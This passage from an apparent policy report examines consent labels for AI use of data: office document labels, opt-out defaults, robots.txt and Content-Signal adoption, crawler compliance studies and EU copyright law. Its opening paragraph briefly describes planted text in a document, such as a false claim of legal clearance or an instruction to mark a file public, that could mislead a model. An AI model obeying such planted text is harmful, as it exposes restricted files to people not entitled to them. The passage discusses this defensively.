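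Text inside a document can also mislead the model. Someone could add a sentence claiming that the legal department has cleared the file for release, or an instruction to mark it as public. Thornton and colleagues avoid this at the moment of access because their gate never reads the document or the wording of the request. Labels can be dishonest too, as when websites sent false privacy codes to Internet Explorer. Designers can limit the damage by letting the model add restrictions but never remove one that a person has set. A misleading sentence then can't unlock a labelled file, though it could still expose an unlabelled one.

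The main argument for declared labels is that content doesn't reveal what its owner decided, and inference can't fully answer it. Contextual integrity supports that argument, since it treats consent as one of the conditions for sharing information, and somebody has to tell the model whether the person consented. Thornton and colleagues make the same distinction within organisations, where they say a model can describe what a document contains but should not decide who receives it. For instance, the US health privacy law HIPAA restricts access to clinical records but doesn't necessarily specify which nurse in a clinic may see which patient's records.

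Supporters can fairly reply that often nobody made an individual decision for the model to guess. The HR employee who didn't label the salary file never decided that colleagues could read it, and a model could apply the company's general policy on pay. This reply is strong for office documents but weak for training opt-outs, because a photographer who hasn't opted out may or may not object to having their work used.

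Thornton and colleagues suggest a division of labour that they have not yet tested. A model would draft the descriptive parts of a label, an accountable person would approve the list of who may receive the document, and ordinary software would enforce it. Work on government archives offers some support for this. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026), which examines whether a local model can identify records of internal deliberation that officials may withhold, cites earlier research in which automatic classification made human reviewers faster and more accurate. Approving a draft is less work than writing a label from scratch, but somebody still has to do it for every document, and a reviewer with hundreds of drafts may approve them without reading them.

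## The case for treating a missing label as a refusal

Most of the systems described so far treat a missing label as permission. A crawler that finds no robots.txt file may fetch the whole site, and Copilot will summarise a salary spreadsheet that nobody tagged. Some critics think this default is the real mistake. If software refused whenever it found no label, a forgotten label would inconvenience people instead of taking away their privacy or control over their work.

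The idea comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, including fail-safe defaults, which means that a system should deny access unless someone has explicitly granted it. Part of their reasoning is that people notice a mistake sooner when it wrongly blocks access than when it wrongly allows it. Suppose an administrator keeps a list of people who may open the payroll folder and forgets to add a new accountant. The accountant can't open the folder, complains, and the administrator fixes the list. If the administrator instead keeps a list of people who may not open it and forgets someone, that person could read everyone's pay for years without anyone noticing, because people don't usually test for access they shouldn't have.

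This argument works well for office assistants, since an employee who can't get a summary will complain. It works less well for web crawlers, because an owner who would have been happy to have a page used for training never finds out that a crawler skipped it. The developer does notice a shortage of data, though, and has the money and staff to ask for permission. In Grudin's terms, the party that benefits from the label would have a reason to get it written.

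Saltzer and Schroeder were also writing about rules that a computer enforces, but a company that ignores opt-outs in robots.txt could just as easily ignore the absence of an opt-in.

### What silence says about consent

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from organ donation. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) describes an online experiment that asked people in one of three ways whether they would be donors. 42% agreed to donate when they had to opt in, 82% remained donors when they had to opt out, and 79% agreed when there was no default and they had to choose.

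Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. The consent rate was 12% in Germany, which used opt-in, and almost 100% in neighbouring Austria, which used opt-out. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, criticises a popular account that presents these figures as the share of people willing to donate. Austria's figure counts everyone who never objected, including people who had never thought about donating.

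Actual donations depend on much more than the default. *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) reports a statistically significant increase in donations under presumed consent. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), concludes that presumed consent is one of many factors and stresses investment in the health care infrastructure that supports organ procurement.

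For AI training, the experiment suggests that a low opt-out rate is poor evidence that people agree, and a low opt-in rate is poor evidence that they object. When respondents had to answer, their choices were much closer to the results under the opt-out default than to those under the opt-in default. If photographers felt about training as those respondents felt about donation, treating silence as a refusal would misrepresent most of them.

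Photographers may well feel differently, because organ donors lose nothing by donating after death, whereas photographers might lose work to a model trained on their pictures. *In the Literature* (2005), a commentary in a medical ethics journal, quotes Johnson and Goldstein's remark that defaults should have little or no effect on people with strong preferences. That would imply that artists who strongly object will opt out anyway, but they can do so only if they know the option exists and can use it everywhere their work appears.

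### The opt-in case for AI training

*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, by researchers at Sony AI, argues that opting out is often impossible in practice. It draws on a 2024 critique of opt-outs by Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who founded a nonprofit that certifies AI companies for training on licensed data.

The first difficulty is that works are copied to sites their creators don't control. An illustrator might post a drawing of a fox on her own website and refuse training in the site's robots.txt file. The same drawing might also appear on a bookshop's product page, in a review and in a fan's social media post. She doesn't control the robots.txt files on those three sites, and the sites may strip out any refusal embedded in the image.

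She would also have to refuse every developer, including those that start up next year. Kelley's proposal would reduce this work considerably, but only for developers that recognise the signal.

The third argument is that an opt-out often comes too late. Once a developer has trained a model on the drawing, a new line in robots.txt does not remove what the model learned. The developer may then use that model's output to train another, after which nobody can trace the illustrator's contribution. A mistaken refusal is easier to reverse, since a developer can add her work to the next training run if she agrees. This is probably the best reason to prefer refusal when her wishes are unknown.

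Permission is also hard to take back. *Yes, But Not Always*, a paper by Sony researchers, points out that someone who agrees to training accepts every future use of the model, for as long as anyone runs it. The paper proposes "nuanced opt-in", which would let people set conditions at three stages: when a developer trains a model, when a user generates something with it and when the user distributes the result. It concentrates on the second stage, where a rights holder can still change the terms after training.

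Their system would work as follows:

1. A user types a request, and one AI agent picks out any specific works or people it refers to.
2. A second agent looks these up in a consent registry, a database where rights holders record their conditions.
3. The second agent compares the request with those conditions. If an artist or work has no entry, the system refuses to use it.
4. If the request passes, the system generates the output and records whose work it used, so that they can receive payment.

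The paper gives the example of a user who asks for "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. In the example, Grimes allows people to combine her voice with their own original recordings, but not with someone else's song. The request fails on that condition, and would fail anyway because "Rolling in the Deep" has no entry. The system then suggests a version of the request that Grimes does allow. She could change her conditions later, or grant permission for a limited time.

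A registry like this could record far more detail than "train-ai=n". It also gives artists a better reason to maintain their labels, because an entry can earn them money. But the check relies on the user naming someone. A user who describes Grimes's voice without using her name might get a similar result, and nobody can give consent for a whole genre such as anime. The paper acknowledges the problem with genres, and also that a song's rights holders may disagree, that it is unclear who should run the registry, and that nobody has established how accurately the agents could verify consent. Famous artists would probably benefit most, since users ask for them by name. Sony also has a commercial interest in licensing, as it owns one of the largest record companies.

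Defaults vary within European law. The EU's copyright directive lets owners opt their works out of data mining, but research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may still mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. The UK's data mining exception covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the UK government proposed adding an opt-out exception similar to the EU's, and many musicians and authors protested that they would have to opt out of a use that had previously required their permission.

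### Cloudflare's changing defaults

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, can change a default without waiting for legislators, and it can block a crawler instead of asking it to stay away. In July 2025 Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would ask the owner of every new domain whether to allow AI crawlers. It called itself the first internet infrastructure company to block AI crawlers by default, but its policy resembles the version of the organ donation question with no default.

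Two months later the company introduced Content Signals, a set of yes-or-no preferences for robots.txt. Cloudflare (2025) defined a missing signal as "no expressed preference". Like "unknown" in Keller and Thomson's draft, this leaves the decision to the crawler's operator.

Cloudflare moved closer to treating a missing label as a refusal in 2026. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced in July that starting on September 15, pages with ads on new domains would by default block crawlers that gather training data and agents that fetch pages on a user's behalf, but would still admit search crawlers. Search Engine Journal reported that existing customers on the free plan who had not changed their settings would move to the same defaults.

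Lee and Becker explain that an ad is a sign that the owner wants a person to see the page. This guess from context protects owners' income better than their wishes. The default does not protect a poet who strongly objects to training but carries no ads, and a shopkeeper who runs ads but wants to appear in a chatbot's answers has to change a setting.

Another part of Cloudflare's July plan proved harder to carry out. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use a single crawler to gather pages for both search and training. Cloudflare intended to block all three crawlers on any site that had chosen to block training, which would also have removed the site from those companies' search results. Few publishers can accept that. Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage* quotes the UK's competition regulator, which found that publishers have "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl them for search.

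Cloudflare softened the plan before it took effect. In August it introduced a setting that refuses training but lets in cooperating search crawlers. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reported that ad-funded domains would now disallow training by default. A company that uses one crawler for both search and training would have to disclose more about it to keep access to those sites. On September 15, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presented the result as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft.

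Under the new setting, Cloudflare blocks crawlers that only gather training data, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The three crawlers that combine search and training can still fetch the page, but are asked in a robots.txt line not to train on it. Rijo (2026) points out in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that whether the page is used for training then depends on the operator honouring that preference. Microsoft doesn't expect to support the new line until early 2027. Owners can choose a stricter setting that blocks all three crawlers, but their sites then disappear from those companies' search indexes.

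So Cloudflare can enforce the refusal against companies with a separate training crawler, but it has to rely on a promise from companies that also run a search engine. A developer could object, as advertisers did with Do Not Track, that site owners never chose Cloudflare's defaults, but the objection matters less when Cloudflare can block the developer's crawler.

### What refusal by default would cost

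Researchers and archivists often collect pages from owners they cannot practically contact. Critics worry that Cloudflare's blocks will also shut out academic projects, security scans and the Internet Archive, which has helped people track data deleted from US government websites. An archive that waited for permission would miss most pages that disappear without warning.

One reply is to exempt research, as EU law already does. Atkinson (2025), in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, wants courts to enforce website terms that forbid scraping, but would exempt nonprofits whose main focus is scientific research. Such an exemption needs to limit how the data is used afterwards. Otherwise a company could train a commercial model on data that an exempt nonprofit had gathered. Websites would also need a way to tell research crawlers from those that only claim to be.

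Small languages could lose more than large ones. Suppose 5% of website owners give permission, whatever language they write in. A language with 50 million sites would still have 2.5 million available, but one with 2,000 would have only 100, which might be too few for a model to learn to write the language well. Developers could ask those 2,000 owners directly, which would cost little compared with the rest of their spending.

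Some publishers in small languages don't want to be included. Cloudflare's 2025 announcement included support from the founding editor of Groundviews, a citizen journalism site, who argued that control over access helps small local-language media keep working. The International Center for Journalists, which helps small news sites in Africa protect their work, also backed it.

Treating a missing label as a refusal also overrides people who never meant to refuse. Of the 1,000 photographers in the second section, 300 object to training. If only one in ten people in each group ever states a preference, treating silence as consent means developers use the pictures of 270 people who object, while treating it as refusal means they leave out 630 people who wouldn't have minded. Someone who supports refusal as the default therefore has to think that using one objector's picture is more than twice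 as bad as leaving out one willing photographer's. That is easy to believe if the model might take work away from the objector, but harder if the picture is a holiday snap.

Refusing unlabelled files causes more immediate problems in offices. If a company has 10,000 files and staff have labelled only 2,000, an AI assistant can't use the other 8,000, most of which are probably meeting notes and slides that anyone could read. Employees would soon label files with whatever made the assistant work, much as companies sent Internet Explorer meaningless privacy codes.

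The assistant could ask for a label instead of refusing outright. When someone requests a summary of an unlabelled file, it could send the owner a short question about who may see it. People would then label only the files that somebody wants to use, which is far less work than labelling everything. The question has to go to the owner because the person who wants the summary has a reason to say the file isn't confidential. Waiting for an answer would delay the summary, perhaps for days if the owner is on leave.

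*Putting public policy defaults to the test* describes Thaler and Sunstein's similar proposal for organ donation, which would make people choose whether to join the donor register. They speculated that this could produce as many donors as presumed consent. That fits Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, in which 79% agreed to donate when they had to choose and 82% when consent was presumed. A recorded answer may also carry more weight than silence. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite New England data in which hospitals recovered organs from medically suitable potential donors at a rate at least 32 percentage points higher if the person had registered. However, people who register may also have families who are more willing to agree.

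A compulsory question works best when someone creates an account, a website or a document. Cloudflare can ask every new customer, but that customer may not own the photographs on the site. Nobody can ask the owner of an abandoned blog or a novelist who died without clear heirs, so a crawler that reaches their pages still needs a default.

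## Website opt-outs from AI use: who sets them and which crawlers obey

Nearly every website already has a robots.txt file, which its owner could use to refuse AI training. Calvano (2025) reports in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* that 94% of 12 million sites had a robots.txt file with at least one instruction in July 2025. But few sites use the file to refuse AI, and when one does, a shop platform or hosting company often wrote the refusal.

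### How a site refuses

An illustrator who wants to appear in search results but not in training data could publish this robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Disallow: /drafts/
```

A site owner can divide a robots.txt file into two groups of rules, separated by a blank line, with each group starting with the names of the crawlers it applies to. Suppose the first group names GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive of web pages is a common source of training data. The owner can use "Disallow: /" to ask both to stay out of the whole site. In the second group, an asterisk covers every crawler the file doesn't name, and the owner can let those crawlers fetch anything outside a drafts folder. The owner can also add a Content-Signal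 line, in the format Cloudflare introduced in 2025, to ask them to use the pages for search but not for training.

A crawler with its own group of rules ignores the rules under the asterisk, which is easy to overlook. If the illustrator narrows the rule for GPTBot and CCBot to "Disallow: /portraits/", both crawlers may fetch her drafts, even if the rules under the asterisk block that folder. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found mistakes in about 1% of the sites they studied, such as a folder path without its opening slash. They also estimated that the program used in an earlier audit misread about 10% of the files before the auditors corrected it.

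The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) lets a site reserve its content from text and data mining without naming individual crawlers. The site states the reservation in a separate file, a tag on the page or a header such as "tdm-reservation: 1" that the server sends with each page. The refusal applies to every developer, including ones the owner has never heard of. Few sites use it. In the five countries that Lawenda examined in *Who sets the consent signal*, TDMRep was the main mechanism for at most 1.73% of opt-outs.

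Owners who rely on "Disallow" have to know each crawler's name. OpenAI alone has three crawlers: GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for its search index, and ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT about it. Liu and colleagues used a list of 24 AI-related names, three of which, including Google-Extended, don't belong to any crawler. An owner disallows Google-Extended to refuse training while still letting Googlebot, which Google uses for both purposes, collect pages for search.

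Atkinson points out that website owners who don't know a bot exists can block it only by disallowing all bots. Some programs also have no distinctive name for owners to list. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, found that the program xAI uses to fetch pages for its Grok models identifies itself as an ordinary Safari or Chrome browser.

Among the sites that opted out by naming crawlers, Lawenda found that between 20% (Poland) and 42% (Slovakia) had named only one company's crawlers. Some of those owners may have objected to that company in particular, but others probably copied a line about GPTBot from a news article and assumed it covered AI in general. Kelley's proposal to let owners name a purpose instead of a crawler would help owners who made that mistake.

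### How many sites opt out, and who set the opt-out

In October 2026 Lawenda visited every domain that Common Crawl had recently recorded in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and 3,445,751 sites responded. A site counted as opting out if it blocked a known generative AI crawler from the whole site, carried "ai-train=no", used TDMRep or gave one of a few rarer signals, such as a plain-language refusal in certain files. Of the sites that responded, 45,837 (1.33%) opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

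These counts seem reliable for the signals they cover. A language model labelled 300 of the sites without seeing Lawenda's classification and agreed on 299 of them. The study could have missed some opt-outs with unusual wording, but another check suggests that it caught at least 83%. Including refusals in terms of use would add little, because they appear on an estimated 0.09% of sites at most. The study doesn't count blocks that companies such as Cloudflare apply in their own networks, because those blocks don't appear in these files.

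Lawenda compared the files with the templates of known vendors and looked for identical files on different sites to find out who had set each opt-out. Vendors' default settings accounted for 78% of the opt-outs in the Czech Republic, 71% in Slovakia, and 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Lawenda calls these default opt-outs "delegated consent" because a platform sets them on behalf of its users.

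Nearly all the Czech and Slovak defaults come from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Its settings page has separate choices for search, AI answers and AI training, with training refused by default. Archived copies show that the resulting line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between early August and mid-September 2026, which suggests Shoptet added it in a single release. Most Czech opt-outs were therefore probably only weeks old when Lawenda counted them. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would have been 0.84%.

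The difference between settings that start on and settings that start off is very large:

| Vendor | Starting position | Share of its sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | Refuses AI crawlers | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | Refuses training | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace's AI setting | Off | 0.19% |

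This isn't an experiment, and shopkeepers may feel differently about AI from other website owners. But attitudes would have to differ enormously to explain a gap between 60% and 2%, and the sudden change at Shoptet suggests that the default is the cause. It is less clear why more than a third of Czech Shoptet shops lack the refusal. About 1% of Shoptet shops permit every use, and the others without the refusal have no Content-Signal line.

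Differences in national law explain much less of the variation in opt-out rates than might be expected. The Slovak copyright act doesn't require an opt-out to take any particular form, while the Czech act requires opt-outs for online works to be machine-readable. Both countries nevertheless have high opt-out rates, because Shoptet serves both. When Lawenda accounted for the platform each site used, the difference from Germany shrank by 90% for the Czech Republic and 84% for Slovakia.

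Very few website owners write their own AI opt-outs. In Poland, Hungary and Germany, the largest group of opt-outs consists of files that appear on only one site, but a language model classified 43% of these files as software-generated. After Lawenda removed trivial differences, such as the site's own address, only 0.23% to 0.44% of sites, depending on the country, still had a unique file that the owner might have written personally. These figures exclude owners who deliberately switched on a vendor's opt-out option.

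### What the lists leave out

These figures are biased because Lawenda took the lists of domains from Common Crawl's records. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks it rarely enters those records. To measure the effect, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, which publishes all 493,505 registered names. Of the 10,000 sampled domains, 7,787 had a working site.

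| | Slovak sites on Common Crawl's list | Random sample of Slovak domains |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that opt out | 2.94% | 4.30% |
| Opt-outs set by a vendor's default | 71% | 30% |
| Opt-outs in a file unique to one site | 22% | 47% |

The list misses about a third of Slovak opt-outs. It also greatly overstates the importance of platforms, because Shoptet's line doesn't block Common Crawl and many other refusals do. Cloudflare's managed file, for example, blocks CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites that used it were missing from the list. The Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason, but no other registry in the study publishes the list of names needed to check. Vendor defaults still account for nearly a third of opt-outs in the Slovak sample, even though legislators expected individuals to exercise this right.

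Sites on a widely used popularity ranking opted out of AI use 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31% opted out. A study of famous websites therefore gives a very misleading picture of how often ordinary ones opt out.

OpenAI announced its GPTBot crawler in August 2023. Chowdhury reports that restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost nothing in April 2023 to over 5% of the text in major training collections by April 2024, and to over a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sites. Lawenda cites a 2024 audit by Longpre and others, which found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that contributed the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random selection. So a low opt-out rate across all sites can still mean a large loss of training data.

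Large publishers also trade away their opt-outs in licensing deals. Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 consistently popular sites and found that 484 had removed their restrictions on GPTBot by October 2024. Many of these belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast. Another 79 sites explicitly allowed GPTBot, including shops that may have wanted the traffic and some popular misinformation sites. Lawenda cites other research finding that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file refuse at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. If crawlers obey these restrictions, the news that remains available for training will tend to be less reliable.

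Owners who opt out may also lose readers. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Some owners who know about the opt-out may reasonably choose not to use it.

### Artists who object but don't opt out

Owners of small sites that don't opt out of AI use may not mind it, may not know about it, or may be unable to prevent it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, about two thirds of them professionals. Over 97% said they would like a way to block AI crawlers from their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of that group said they would be likely to use it.

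Even among the 38 artists who had heard of robots.txt and had a personal website, 27 had not used it, most commonly because they didn't know how. Nine said they couldn't control what the file contained.

The researchers then checked 1,182 artists' websites, over 78% of which used one of eight hosting services or plans. Four of the eight gave customers no way to change robots.txt, and two others let them refuse search engines but not AI. Wix's paid plan let customers edit the file directly, but none of the artists on that plan had, and the researchers themselves found the editing page confusing. Only Squarespace offered a simple switch for refusing AI, which 49 of its 293 artists (17%) had turned on.

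That is far above the 0.19% of Squarespace sites with the opt-out in Lawenda's data, so artists seem to act on strong feelings more often than other site owners, though most still don't. If the share of Squarespace artists who wanted to refuse was 75%, as in the survey, then fewer than one in four who wanted to refuse had done so, even with a one-click switch. In the formula from the first section, the chance that someone sets the label would be about 0.23.

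This estimate is rough because it combines two different groups of artists, and people don't always do what they say in a survey they would do. The researchers also recruited through artists' own networks, where people worried about AI may have been more willing to answer. But even if only half of the Squarespace artists objected, about two thirds of the objectors would still have no opt-out.

### Which crawlers obey

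Kim and others (2025), cited in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026), analysed 40 days of visits by 130 bots that declared their names. They tried three versions of a robots.txt file and found that bots obeyed less often as the rules became stricter. Bots that gather data for search engine optimisation obeyed most, search engines' own crawlers were among the worst, and AI bots came in between. This is discouraging for AI opt-outs, which usually take the strictest form, barring bots from the whole site. However, some of the apparent disobedience came from impostors using the name of a well-behaved bot.

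Liu and colleagues found better compliance among the large AI companies. They set up two websites, one that refused all crawlers and one that refused AI crawlers by name, and observed them from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited uninvited. Seven obeyed, including GPTBot, CCBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, downloaded the robots.txt file but ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file.

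Small companies' programs that fetch pages on a user's behalf obeyed opt-outs much less often. OpenAI's store offered thousands of add-on apps for ChatGPT, some of which could retrieve web pages through other companies' crawlers. Liu's team identified 23 such crawlers and asked each to visit a page that its site's robots.txt file barred it from visiting. Only one read the file and obeyed it. Twenty never requested the file, one usually didn't, and one had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly. The crawlers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant did obey when the researchers asked them for a page in November 2024.

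OpenAI's practice seems to have changed since then. Chen and colleagues tested services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI between September and November 2026. They gave every test page a unique address and hid codes in its text to match each answer to the visit that produced it. Anthropic's program had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page visits. The researchers saw no request for the file from ChatGPT-User and none that they could attribute to xAI. OpenAI's documentation now says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each visit.

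The test sites allowed every crawler, so Chen and colleagues measured whether crawlers requested robots.txt, not whether they obeyed a refusal. But a crawler that never reads the file can follow its rules only if another part of the company's system supplies them. If a site owner disallowed ChatGPT-User in 2024, the opt-out may therefore have worked at first and later stopped working, even though the file hadn't changed.

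OpenAI has a reasonable argument that asking ChatGPT to read a page is similar to clicking a link in a browser, which doesn't check robots.txt. Google also exempts programs that users control, such as feed readers. But the comparison is weaker after the visit, because Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all kept the fetched page and used it to answer other customers' questions. A browser doesn't do that, and the site's owner can't tell from one visit how many people received an answer based on it.

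Even blocking xAI's program by its network address would be difficult. It sent a median of six requests per question, and 8,286 requests came from 7,774 different addresses. In a sample of 100 requests, 62 came from internet and phone providers, which also connect ordinary readers.

### Content that arrives by another route

A chatbot can repeat text from a site that its own crawler never visited. Seiden and colleagues traced where chatbots got their text by building 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each crawler received its own version of the text, with different details in ten places. For example, a fictional Alice might come from New York in the version served to Google's crawler and from Los Angeles in the version served to another. A chatbot that answered "New York" had then probably got its information through Google. The researchers could link 18 chatbots to the crawlers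 that supplied them.

Ten of the 18 chatbots repeated details that the sites had given only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Some arrangements between chatbots and search engines are public, such as Claude's use of Brave's search engine, but others are not. Refusing a chatbot company's own crawler doesn't stop the chatbot from getting a site's content through a search engine. To prevent that, the site's owner might have to leave the search index altogether.

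The researchers also tested what happens when a site owner opts out late. After two months, they took ten of the sites offline and added a robots.txt file refusing all bots to the other ten. They questioned the chatbots one and two weeks later, in March and April 2026. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned content from both groups of sites. Only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped returning content from both groups.

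The 12 companies did not necessarily break the rules, because their crawlers had collected the pages while the sites were open, and robots.txt governs where a crawler may go, not how pages already collected are used. The researchers did not test a site that had opted out from the start. The result is still poor for owners, because many learn about the opt-out only after their work has been online for years.

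| Research | Period | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and others | 40 days (published 2025) | 130 self-declared bots, three sets of rules | Stricter rules, less obedience |
| Liu and colleagues | September 2024 to March 2025 | AI crawlers that arrived uninvited | 7 of 9 obeyed |
| Liu and colleagues | November 2024 | Third-party crawlers behind ChatGPT apps | 1 of 23 obeyed |
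| Seiden and colleagues | March to April 2026 | Chatbots' answers after a site refused or closed | 12 of 18 still used the content in both cases |
| Chen and colleagues | September to November 2026 | Whether three companies' fetchers requested robots.txt | Anthropic did; no sign that OpenAI or xAI did |

Together, the tests suggest that the big companies' training crawlers mostly obey robots.txt, while programs that fetch pages for users often don't check it. According to TollBit figures reported by PPC Land, 15% of AI fetchers in Europe reached addresses a site had disallowed. TollBit helps publishers charge AI firms and benefits if they think robots.txt isn't enough, so its figure deserves more caution than the academic tests.

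None of these tests covers the Content-Signal line, which accounts for 81% of Czech opt-outs and 75% of Slovak ones. Platforms have spread this form of opt-out more successfully than any other, but it is also the hardest for a site owner to check, because server logs don't show whether content was used for training.

### What European law requires

Opt-outs have legal force in the EU. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work, including commercial AI developers, copy it for text and data mining. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if the rights holder has "expressly reserved" the work in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means for content online. Under Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose AI models must have a policy for detecting such opt-outs and respecting them.

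Neither law specifies which signals count as an opt-out. The European Commission opened a consultation on acceptable protocols in December 2025 but had published no list by October 2026. National laws also differ on the form an opt-out must take. German law recognises one for online works only if it is machine-readable, Polish law also requires metadata, and Slovak law does not require any particular form. An ordinary sentence on a website refusing AI training may therefore be a valid opt-out for a Slovak publisher but not for a German one.

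Courts have begun to rule on what counts as a valid opt-out, and they don't agree. In October 2024 the District Court of Amsterdam, in a case about a news monitoring service, found that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not enough. If other courts follow it, owners who named only one company's crawlers might have reserved no rights against anyone else. The Budapest Court of Appeal, in a case about a search engine, accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection.

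In the best-known case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit that compiles image datasets for AI training. In 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg suggested in passing that a refusal in ordinary language might be machine-readable, presumably because software can now understand it. This reading would help owners who can't edit robots.txt, but it would also make developers interpret the terms of every site they visit. The legal scholar Quintais thinks it contradicts the directive's explanatory text.

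On appeal in December 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg called the question disputed. It described the legal requirement as open to any technology and mentioned robots.txt and TDMRep among the forms under discussion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 3, 2026, and its ruling is reportedly due on December 17. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice, in *Like Company v Google Ireland*, whether training a language model involves copying and whether Article 4 covers it. If the answer to either question is no, the Article 4 opt-out would lose much of its purpose, because training might need no permission from authors if it involves no copying, and might always need their permission if the copying falls outside Article 4.

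The compliance tests don't settle whether companies obey declared signals more often where the law requires it, as defenders of those signals predict. Most training crawlers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues already obeyed robots.txt before the AI Act's duties for model providers took effect in August 2025. The programs that ignore robots.txt mostly fetch pages for users, and their operators can argue that a rule about training doesn't apply. A better test would compare how the same crawler treats European and other sites, before and after a regulator issues a fine.

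### Is a platform's default the owner's decision?

The directive gives rights holders the right to refuse. A Czech shopkeeper who has never opened Shoptet's AI settings has "ai-train=no" in the shop's robots.txt file, and so does one who read the settings and agreed with them. The lines are identical, so a crawler can't tell which shopkeeper made a choice. A cautious developer will respect both, but a less cautious one could argue that neither counts as an express reservation without proof that the owner made it.

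Lawenda considers the legal question open. The Hamburg appeal ruling offers platforms some support, because the court treated an image agency's reservation as the photographer's own. But the photographer had chosen that agency to market the pictures, and it acted as a licensee under their contract, whereas a shopkeeper hires Shoptet to run a website. Shoptet could reply that its help pages explain the setting and that customers can change it at any time, and people are often bound by standard terms they never read. Courts may also hesitate to throw out thousands of refusals for giving owners too much protection.

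Counting how many owners leave the default alone can't show whether it matches what they want, as with Austria's organ donation figures. Lawenda suggests surveying owners on hosted platforms to find out whether they know about the setting. A survey could also ask what they would choose, after explaining that a refusal might affect whether AI products mention their shop.

Shoptet could get stronger evidence by repeating Johnson and Goldstein's three-way experiment with new customers, preselecting refusal for some, preselecting permission for others and making the rest choose. If 60% refused when refusal was preselected and 55% refused when they had to choose, the default would represent most owners fairly well. If only 15% refused when they had to choose, about three quarters of the refusals under the default would be ones owners wouldn't have chosen themselves. Cloudflare may already have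 relevant data from the question it asks owners of new domains, and it could publish how they answer.

Platforms could state in each opt-out signal whether the site owner chose it or the platform set it by default, which would let courts and researchers treat the two differently. But platforms have a reason not to, because developers might then ignore every opt-out marked as a default. A platform that wants its customers' opt-outs to hold up in court would probably do better to ask each customer once and keep a record of the answer.

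Even then, the shopkeeper may not hold the rights to the shop's pictures. The Hamburg court could trace the agency's refusal to the photographer through a contract, but a shop's robots.txt file does not show whether such a contract exists.

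## Licence, copyright and consent fields stored with data

A copyright field inside a photograph can go wherever the photograph goes, whereas a robots.txt file applies only to the site that publishes it. A licence can likewise accompany each copy of a dataset, and a hospital can attach a consent tag to part of a patient's record. In principle, such a label would still apply to an illustrator's drawing after it ends up on other people's sites. But most images and datasets don't have these labels, and people who build something new from the data often omit them.

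### Copyright notices in an image dataset

CommonPool is a collection of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions, which its curators took from Common Crawl's archive for training AI models. It doesn't contain the images, so users have to download them from those addresses. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) searched 4.8 million of the English-captioned images for copyright notices.

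| Where the researchers looked | Images with a notice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright field in the file's metadata | 108,951 | 2.27% |
| Caption | 10,585 | 0.22% |
| Text visible in the image | 4,307 | 0.09% |
| Any of these places | 123,096 | 2.56% |

The separate counts add up to only 747 more than the combined total, so hardly any image had a notice in more than one place. Software that read only the captions would therefore miss over 90% of the notices. A sample ten times larger gave almost the same percentages, which suggests that about 122 million English-captioned images in the full dataset have a notice.

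The notices are an imperfect guide to what owners want. US copyright protects a photograph from the moment someone takes it, with or without a notice, so an empty field doesn't make the picture free to use. Some notices are Creative Commons licences that allow reuse. The audit also can't distinguish fields that photographers never filled in from fields that a website stripped out.

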